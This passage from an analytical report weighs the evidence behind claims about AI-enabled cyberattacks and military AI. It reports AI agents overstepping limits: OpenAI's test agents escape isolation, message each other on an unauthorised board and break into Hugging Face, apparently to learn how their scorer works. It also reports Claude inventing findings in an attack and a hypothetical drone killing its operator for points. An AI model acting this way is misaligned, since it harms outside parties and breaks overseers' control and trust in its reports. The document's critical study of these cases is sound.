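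The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. Hackers have used automatic scanners for decades, so if each action counts as a unit, software would have done most of the work in many older attacks too. If the figure referred to hours of skilled labour, one person could do the work of five to ten. Without knowing how often such groups succeed by hand, nobody can tell whether a handful of successes out of 30 is a good or a poor result, or whether Claude helped.

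Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is the most believable part of Anthropic's report, because a company trying to advertise its model's power would have little reason to include it.

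Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic left out of its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. AI Incident Database's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reproduces an article in which others call the report "made up".

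Beaumont's complaint about traces is valid, because without them a company that feared it was among the 30 targets could not search its own records for the attackers, and rival security firms could not test Anthropic's claim about who they were. The report could still be accurate, since Anthropic could read the group's exchanges with Claude and nobody else could. The complaint about off-the-shelf techniques concerns how hard the attack was to stop. If the methods were familiar, well-defended targets had a fair chance of detecting them, however much of the work the AI did.

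Anthropic has since described many more cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 GTG-style codes under the company's September 2026 misuse report. The number may be higher because misuse has grown, because Anthropic has got better at finding it, or just because the company decided to publish more.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), claimed in its subtitle that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven". Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers looked at about 2,800 attacks. Two of them worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

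The headline figure came from a narrower claim, which attributed 80.83 per cent of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". The paper had classified the attackers rather than the individual attacks. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who tracked several of the groups, mocked this method in a post copied to the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the paper counted a group as using AI if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and never explained how that had been established. By this method, all of a gang's attacks would count as AI attacks if it had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

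The claim became stronger as people repeated it. An MIT Sloan blog post said that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 ransomware attacks and stressed that the statistic came from real-world data.

The paper's evidence also failed to support its classification of the groups. Beaumont, quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, said that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and that it included Emotet, which had not existed for years. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, checked the American government advisories the paper cited and found that none mentioned AI.

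MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in autumn 2025 and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the blog post a more neutral title. Unlike most claims about AI attacks, the paper gave a total number of attacks, but it lacked a defensible count of those in which AI had played a part. Its withdrawal removes a reason to believe that AI was involved in 80 per cent of them, but is not evidence that the share was small.

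### PromptLock

The security firm ESET announced in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (August 2025) that it had discovered "PromptLock". PromptLock sends prepared instructions to a freely available language model, which writes the attack scripts on the spot and decides whether to steal a victim's files or encrypt them.

ESET found samples of AI-powered ransomware on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The samples came from New York University, whose engineering school had built the program to show what such an attack might look like. A university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that ESET had picked up a sample from VirusTotal by mistake. The prototype does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

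ESET's press release called PromptLock a proof of concept, which was more careful than many of the headlines, but added that the threat was "very real". On 3 September, about a week after the announcement, the firm added a note about the university's research but still called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is true only if "ransomware" covers any program built to hold files to ransom, whether or not criminals have used it.

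PromptLock had no victims. Anyone could examine its samples, and the people who had written the program recognised it, so the misunderstanding was cleared up within days. Nobody could check Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 in this way.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry titled *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). According to the entry, the program caused no harm, but someone who counted entries without reading them would include it in the total.

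PromptLock also became a weaker argument for the overestimation framing. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later found other malware in real use that calls on language models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

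Early accounts described a single agent. Realtid's *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (2026), an article in a Swedish business publication, reports that it took more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, each published a report. All three agree that OpenAI's agents were responsible and that about 700 of some 1,200 took part. METR also found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

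The case meets most of the criteria for a checkable report. The victim is named and announced the attack before anyone knew who was behind it, outside investigators examined it, and the agents carried it out. However, there is no comparison with what a team of human hackers would have needed to do the same.

The agents were in contact and one agent's actions could influence the rest, so the 58 per cent figure is not each agent's chance of joining an attack. Statistically, the agents' behaviour is closer to one event than to 700. To estimate how often such attacks happen, we would need to know how many similar tests ended without any attack on an outsider.

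On 31 July OpenAI said it had found more cases of agents getting out of their test environments, though on a limited scale. In September Australia said one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health statistics portal in June, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

Realtid took the break-in as proof that worries about AI attacks were more than theoretical. The case supports an important part of the weaponisation framing, because the agents attacked a real company outside their test and their operator did not stop them in time.

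The same facts can also be described as careless engineering. A company set more than a thousand programs to practise hacking, its isolation failed, and it took a week after the attack ended to trace the attack to its own programs. On this description, calling the agents "rogue" makes no more sense than calling a lorry with faulty brakes "rogue". The human terms carry the same risk as the routine name UNDERSTAND that McDermott complained about. Business Today, for example, reported in a headline that one of OpenAI's agents "allegedly lied". Even METR wrote that the attack seemed mainly "motivated" by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

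Described without any suggestion of malice, METR found that most of what the agents did was useful for learning how the test was scored. This description is just as worrying as a forecast, because companies will keep training and testing agents with automatic scores.

Bad engineering and dangerous behaviour can both be part of the explanation. Poor isolation explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it. The reports do not support the strongest form of the weaponisation claim, because they show that OpenAI failed to notice in time, not that it tried to stop the agents and could not.

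### The South Korean bank attacks

The best-documented bank attacks of autumn 2026 happened in South Korea. By 5 October, seven financial firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The thieves took data including names, contact details, incomes and loan limits. The financial regulator saw no sign that they had obtained data directly usable for payments. Jhoo (2026) reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* that police opened a formal investigation on 6 October and soon expanded the team from 28 people to 43.

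The attacks are therefore well confirmed, but the early figures for their size were too low. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* gave revised numbers on 28 October:

| Firm | Customers affected, early October | Customers affected, 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 | 43,246 |
| Shinhan Bank | About 25,000 | 25,729 |
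| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 | 2,210 |

The evidence that AI was involved comes mainly from the American security firm CrowdStrike, which published its findings on 7 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one network address, where it found ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in computer systems. It also found instructions in Chinese for a model on how to conduct such a search. A second address held records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. Other investigators can look for these addresses and files, so this evidence is easier to check than what Anthropic published about GTG-1002.

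The same records show that a headline can easily name the wrong model. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and xAI's Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code. Because Claude Code can direct other companies' models, finding it on a server does not prove that the attacker used Claude for the hacking. The Business Times reports that the attacker did ask Claude where criminals usually sell Korean data.

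CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, someone asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, after first giving a birth date that would make the researcher 19. A man who answered the phone at the number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it. Police warned that most of the 28 network addresses they had found were used to hide the attacker's real location.

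Korean officials were more cautious about AI's role. President Lee Jae Myung spoke of "signs" that hackers had used AI in some of the attacks, but Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* noted that the authorities had not established that AI carried them out. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that people would need weeks or months to plan and carry out such large attacks, and inferred that the hackers had probably used AI. Speed is weak evidence by itself, because a team could prepare for months and then carry out all the attacks in one week. But combined with the traces CrowdStrike found, it makes a good case that AI did much of the searching.

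It is less clear whether the attacks would have failed without AI. In *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, Pape (2026) argues that the banks seem to have failed at ordinary security. The attacker avoided their core systems and targeted weaker ones that loan agents and employees used, probably trying passwords stolen in earlier leaks. Lee Eog-weon, chair of the Financial Services Commission, admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

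Criminals were already attacking banks through their suppliers. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise are rewriting the financial sector* (2026) found that about 30 per cent of breaches at financial institutions in 2025 involved a supplier, and that attackers' ways of getting in had changed little from earlier years.

The number of people affected was not unusual either. The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* notes that earlier breaches exposed nearly 3 million customers at Lotte Card and more than 33 million accounts at the retailer Coupang. The number of firms the attacker reached within days does stand out. It fits the idea that AI reduces the effort each attempt takes, and it suggests these defences would also have been weak against a patient human.

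Another Korean case almost allows a comparison of hacking with and without AI. Police arrested seven people accused of hacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses, between September 2025 and October 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the alleged ringleader began to use AI heavily in August, and the operation then grew significantly. Monthly attack counts from before and after August would be valuable evidence, although by then he had also had nearly a year of practice. He had previously worked as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The group demanded a total of only about $272,000.

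### Other reported attacks on banks

The evidence for attacks on banks elsewhere is more mixed. In November a criminal group called n0n published data from Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Hackers Leak User Data From JPMorgan, Visa, and Mastercard*, the companies told reporters that the data was marketing information, such as names and email addresses, which the group had obtained through outside suppliers. TechSpot's *JPMorgan, Visa, and Mastercard customer data leaked on the dark web* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 16,000 customers and 124 bank employees.

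AI's part in n0n's attacks is much less certain than the leak. The headline of National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* presents the use of AI agents as the group's own claim, but the article then states as fact that n0n attacks its victims with independent AI agents. The group has an incentive to make this claim, since an extortion gang gains from seeming unstoppable. The article also says n0n had 365 victims in three months, or about four a day, while Wilkins cites a security firm's average of two attacks a day.

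The largest claim comes from the security company Straiker, which says criminals used agents running on Claude, Grok and Kimi, a Chinese model, to target more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that the figure counts targets, not successful break-ins, and that nobody has published the banks' names or independently verified all the alleged targets. Straiker also reports that the models refused some requests, and that the attackers then switched to existing attack code.

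CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These attacks are more serious than a leak of marketing data because they moved money. An official warning is better evidence than a criminal's boast, but it does not show how much of the work AI did.

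*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) blamed some of the bank and airline system failures in mid-November on faulty software repairs. AI tools had found so many security flaws that companies were rushing out fixes, and some of the fixes broke things. Fortune published the article on 18 November, a day after running a headline that said the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

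*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that experts thought the surge in patches was a likely cause, and that the Director of National Intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related to one another. The head of the national bank regulator called the failure at JPMorgan "an isolated incident". AI probably contributed to some of the outages, but through the work of defenders rather than attackers.

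### Looking for denominators

Few reports on the bank attacks say how many attempts failed. On 7 October, the Korea Times listed seven Korean banks, of which five had lost data and two had detected attempts without a confirmed leak. The attacks' success rate cannot be calculated from this list, because a bank that blocked an intruder without noticing anything unusual would not be on it.

Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* reports that a group linked to China used AI tools against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Researchers confirmed that the group got into at least nine of them. If those figures are right, the known success rate was below 5 per cent, although some organisations may not yet know they were breached. Nine break-ins in 11 days would still be a good result for an attacker who spends little on each attempt.

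South Korean authorities recorded about 4.4 million attempts to access financial systems from North Korean network addresses, with no confirmed breach, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean IP addresses linked to 4.4 million attempts*. These were mostly scans, which check systems for a possible way in. A program can run millions of scans without AI, so the figure does not measure how well AI-assisted attacks work.

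Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told the reporters covering the November outages that about 100,000 software flaws had become public in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or roughly 1.4 per cent. This is evidence against treating every newly found flaw as a future attack. The figure is a minimum, because some exploitation goes unnoticed and attackers may still use flaws that have only just become public. It also does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

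Attackers have become faster at exploiting new flaws, but not only because of AI. CrowdStrike (2026) says the trend began before the most capable AI models appeared, but expects those models to speed it up. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December that such models were already "accelerating massively" the speed at which attackers could target any institution. Tonella is well placed to know what ING faces, but the article gives no figures to support his claim.

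A real statistic can change meaning as it spreads. Snyder (2026), in *Is This What They Are Preparing For?*, says that AI cyberattacks on American banks are up 89 per cent in 2026. The CrowdStrike finding he quotes in support covers 2025, is not limited to banks, and counts attacks by "adversaries with AI capabilities". Like the withdrawn ransomware paper, it classifies the attackers, so the figure would rise if existing gangs adopted AI but their attacks stayed exactly the same.

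## Evidence from military use

Apart from hacking, armies build AI into weapons that kill people directly, so here one can take the weaponisation framing literally. Reports on military AI often merge three different uses:

- Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last seconds of its flight, after a person has chosen the target.
- Target recommendation sifts images, messages and other records and proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack.
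- An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that attack.

When a soldier picks out a tank and a drone keeps flying towards it, that shows only that software can steer. Telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle is harder, and most of the field evidence has no bearing on whether software can do it.

### Two stories that outran their evidence

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the fighters of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating convoys (reprinted in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by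 machine vision. The panel said its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

That describes what the drone could do. The panel never stated that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, and its use of "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit which target. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* nevertheless reported that, according to the UN, an AI drone may have killed people for the first time without human consultation. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful, noting that the panel had not said whether there were casualties. In Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu also noted that the panel was not certain.

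An article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints debunks the headlines but also contains a slip. It says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, whereas the panel's paragraph uses that phrase about the forces' Pantsir anti-aircraft systems.

More investigation on the ground might not have settled the matter. The weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 flying itself looks exactly like one flown by a person. Artillery and missiles were hitting the same convoys, so investigators could not have told from the wreckage which deaths the drones had caused. Whether this was the "first" autonomous killing also depends on the definition, because Israel's Harpy has hunted for enemy radars by itself since the 1980s. According to the same UN paragraph, the government's side had disabled Haftar's drones by jamming them, a detail few headlines included.

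The other story began in May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences, according to The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023). In his account, the drone killed its operator after being told to spare a target, because the operator was keeping it from earning points.

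Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to a summary by the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. According to The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*, he also said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that people went on sharing the original version.

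Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was right that a badly written scoring rule can reward behaviour its author would hate, but a thought experiment cannot show that any real system would find that solution, or how often. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are much better evidence of software pursuing a high score in harmful ways, because they took real actions and left records.

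### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The best field evidence concerns terminal guidance. A pilot flying an explosive drone by radio often loses the signal near the target, where jamming is strongest. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a target while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target through the camera and steers the rest of the way.

The most quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes her estimate that AI raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent by steering for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

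The gain may be smaller than it appears, because guidance that takes over in the last kilometre cannot help a drone that crashed or was shot down before then. If a share q of drones get close enough to lock on, and a share g of those hit, the overall hit rate is q × g. An overall rate of 75 per cent would therefore require at least three-quarters of all drones to get close enough to lock on. If crews lose more than a quarter on the way, the figure must describe only the drones that got close, and multiplying it by the number launched would overstate the number of hits.

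Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, roughly 0.5 per cent of its purchases, and that Bondar thought the army wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The article concluded that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if Ukraine flew the same number of drones and half of them went from a 15 per cent hit rate to 75 per cent, hits would triple from about 15 to 45 per 100 drones. A twelvefold increase would also need about four times as many drones.

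Other counts of drones that got through are much lower:

| Drones counted | Share that hit | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand to the end | 10–20% | Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine |
| AI guidance at the end | 70–80% | Bondar |
| Ukrainian long-range drones sent against well-defended Russian sites | About 10% | Ukrainian officers, to the British think tank RUSI |
| Russian Shahed-type drones since April 2025 | 11.5–18.7% of all launched | An American research institute |

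The RUSI figure comes from Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, and the Shahed figure from the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Neither figure is specifically about AI-guided drones, and both cover long flights past layered defences, so they don't contradict Bondar. They show how much a hit rate depends on the defences a drone faces. The rate also depends on which drones are counted, and the Shahed range becomes 19.5 to 32.3 per cent if the institute counts only armed drones and not decoys.

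The Kyiv Independent reports that small explosive drones now cause around 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. That figure covers all small drones, and human pilots may have flown most of them all the way to the target, so it does not measure AI's contribution.

Terminal guidance spread quickly once it worked. According to Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, the technology reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026. Ukrainian developers had started work on it by mid-2023, so even under the pressure of war they needed about two years to change the fighting.

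There is much less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues found in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that people in Ukraine still make the lethal decisions, and that limits in communication and reliability make small human-machine teams more practical than autonomous swarms. They had good access, since they interviewed soldiers and drone developers, but were not completely independent, because a NATO command supported the work. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also calls full autonomy an aspiration.

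Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield, at least not yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* describes her later claim that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. This remains uncertain because, as in Libya, an observer cannot see who or what chose the target.

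Some autonomous functions have also failed. Euromaidan Press notes that Russia tried AI guidance on its Lancet drones about a year before Ukraine's version spread, and apparently dropped it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukraine's ground robots, which carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, as still experimental. Armies have reason to hide failures from the enemy, and manufacturers from customers, so the public record probably omits some.

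### Software that proposes targets

An error in target recommendation can do more harm than a drone that misses, which wastes a cheap drone. If the system recommends the wrong person, a more accurate weapon is more likely to hit them.

Suppose that software screens a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters. The share of civilians it flags by mistake determines how far anyone can trust the list:

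| Civilians flagged by mistake | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |

In the middle row, the software classifies 99 per cent of civilians correctly, but 35 per cent of the people on its list are still civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could advertise the first and a critic could cite the second.

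People are supposed to catch such errors. Checking the 27,800 names in the middle row would take about 154 hours at 20 seconds each, or 13,900 hours at half an hour each. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI's main value in Ukraine was to shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it. With target lists, the time saved can come from spending less time on checks, which adds to people's tendency, described by Khlaaf, to defer to the machine.

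The best-known case is Lavender, an older system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, that a check had found about 10 per cent of its choices to be wrong, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database that helped analysts compare sources. The error rate rests on the testimony of anonymous officers, which is serious evidence, but outsiders could not repeat the check.

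Nasu mentions an American precedent, the National Security Agency's SKYNET project, which experimented with machine learning to pick out targets. Choosing them from patterns such as how people used their phones did not produce the desired results. These cases support Khlaaf's warning that a system can perform poorly and still be lethal, but none of them supports the idea of an unstoppable weapon.

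### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers use games to study how language models behave in nuclear crises, because nobody can test them in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in pairs, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could lie about their intentions, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

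At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it deliberately. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

The rules help to explain this. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory almost automatically. Both sides' forces also suffered losses in the fighting, but the leaders had no families or voters to consider and could not be physically harmed. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

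Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The difference is a good reason not to judge a model safe from a single kind of test, but it is weak evidence about what a model would recommend in a real war. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

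Models look more cautious when they have no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models expert-written scenarios and asked them to choose from a fixed list of responses. In crises that could escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

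The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so each game had roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the deadlines, the rival's moves or the differences between the models.

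Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not know whether the next run would give the same kind of answer. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Since no human experts answered the same questions, the study cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people.

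### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the unreliability of language models became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* says that Anthropic tried to stop the department from using its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for military purposes. Marcus says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted the use of the company's models in autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus considers the models too unreliable for either use, and OpenAI's contract weak and full of loopholes.

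That unreliability can support either framing. Someone who thinks AI is oversold can argue that talk of machine armies is premature if a model cannot safely fire a weapon alone. Someone who fears AI weapons can reply that the government punished a supplier for setting limits, so unreliable models may end up in weapons anyway. Both accept that the models are unreliable, but they disagree about whether armies will hold back until the technology is good enough, which more tests of the models would not settle.

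Surveillance is different because better models would make the problem worse. A government that wants to read everyone's messages gains more from a model that makes fewer mistakes. People who object only that the technology doesn't work will have no argument left if it improves.

### Jamming, supply and adaptation

In Ukraine, AI has weakened jamming, an important defence against drones. A drone that steers itself in the last part of its flight no longer needs the radio link that jamming cuts, and Trench Art reports that such drones are now spreading fast enough to affect the battlefield. Drones that need no AI had already made jamming less effective. From 2024, both armies faced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signal. Kostiuk and colleagues say at one point that these drones made the jamming race obsolete, but elsewhere they describe electronic warfare as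 a continuing contest.

Defenders responded by going back to physical defences, such as improvised armour, gunfire and cheap drones that ram other drones. AI also helps defenders by aiming these interceptors at their targets. Most individual drones can be stopped, as the low hit rates at well-defended sites show. Large waves are a harder problem, because an attacker who can accept losing most of the drones may still get a few through.

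Whether a defender can keep up then depends on cost. If an attacker sends 20 drones worth $50,000 each, stopping them with missiles at $1 million apiece costs $20 million, 20 times what the attacker spent. A defender with interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and work half the time would need about 40 of them, at a total cost of $200,000. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine had moved in this direction, from a severe financial imbalance to rough parity in defending areas far from the front.

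Attackers also have to keep producing and adapting their weapons. Ukraine's drones depend on foreign parts and on commercial satellite services that a single provider can restrict, and each new defence can make an existing design useless. The Australian Army Research Centre regards the ability to design, produce, adapt and counter drones quickly as a core part of fighting power. This advantage needs constant renewal, unlike the lasting monopoly that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of.

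Drones can also stop attacks. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, partly because Ukrainian drones kept killing the infantry. A Ukrainian newspaper has reason to favour that account, and not all the drones it describes were AI-guided. Still, if cheap drones had given attackers an advantage that defenders could not counter, Russia's army, which had more men and missiles, should have been advancing faster.

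## How the kinds of evidence disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, declined to release the model to the public. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics called this marketing, and over the following months companies, researchers and programmers tested the claim in different ways. Their results often seemed to conflict, partly because people failed to distinguish vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in a program) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

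### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. They wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They also said that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

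Anthropic's evidence on exploits came from comparing Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so ten times, a success rate of about 0.14 per cent, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

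The evidence on discovery was harder to check. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but programmers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of them, so it kept the details of the rest secret. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave 89 per cent of them the same severity rating as the model. The "thousands" are an extrapolation from those 198 reports, which may not be typical of the rest because Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws it considered most severe.

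Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of the secret documents so that outsiders could hold it to account later. Any change to a document changes its fingerprint, so once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April. A match would prove what Anthropic knew and when, but not how serious the flaw is.

Carlini and colleagues expected models like Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be "tumultuous". Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, providing selected companies and open-source projects with early access and up to $100 million in usage credits.

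Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to wait. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

### The price of a 27-year-old flaw

Anthropic's best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

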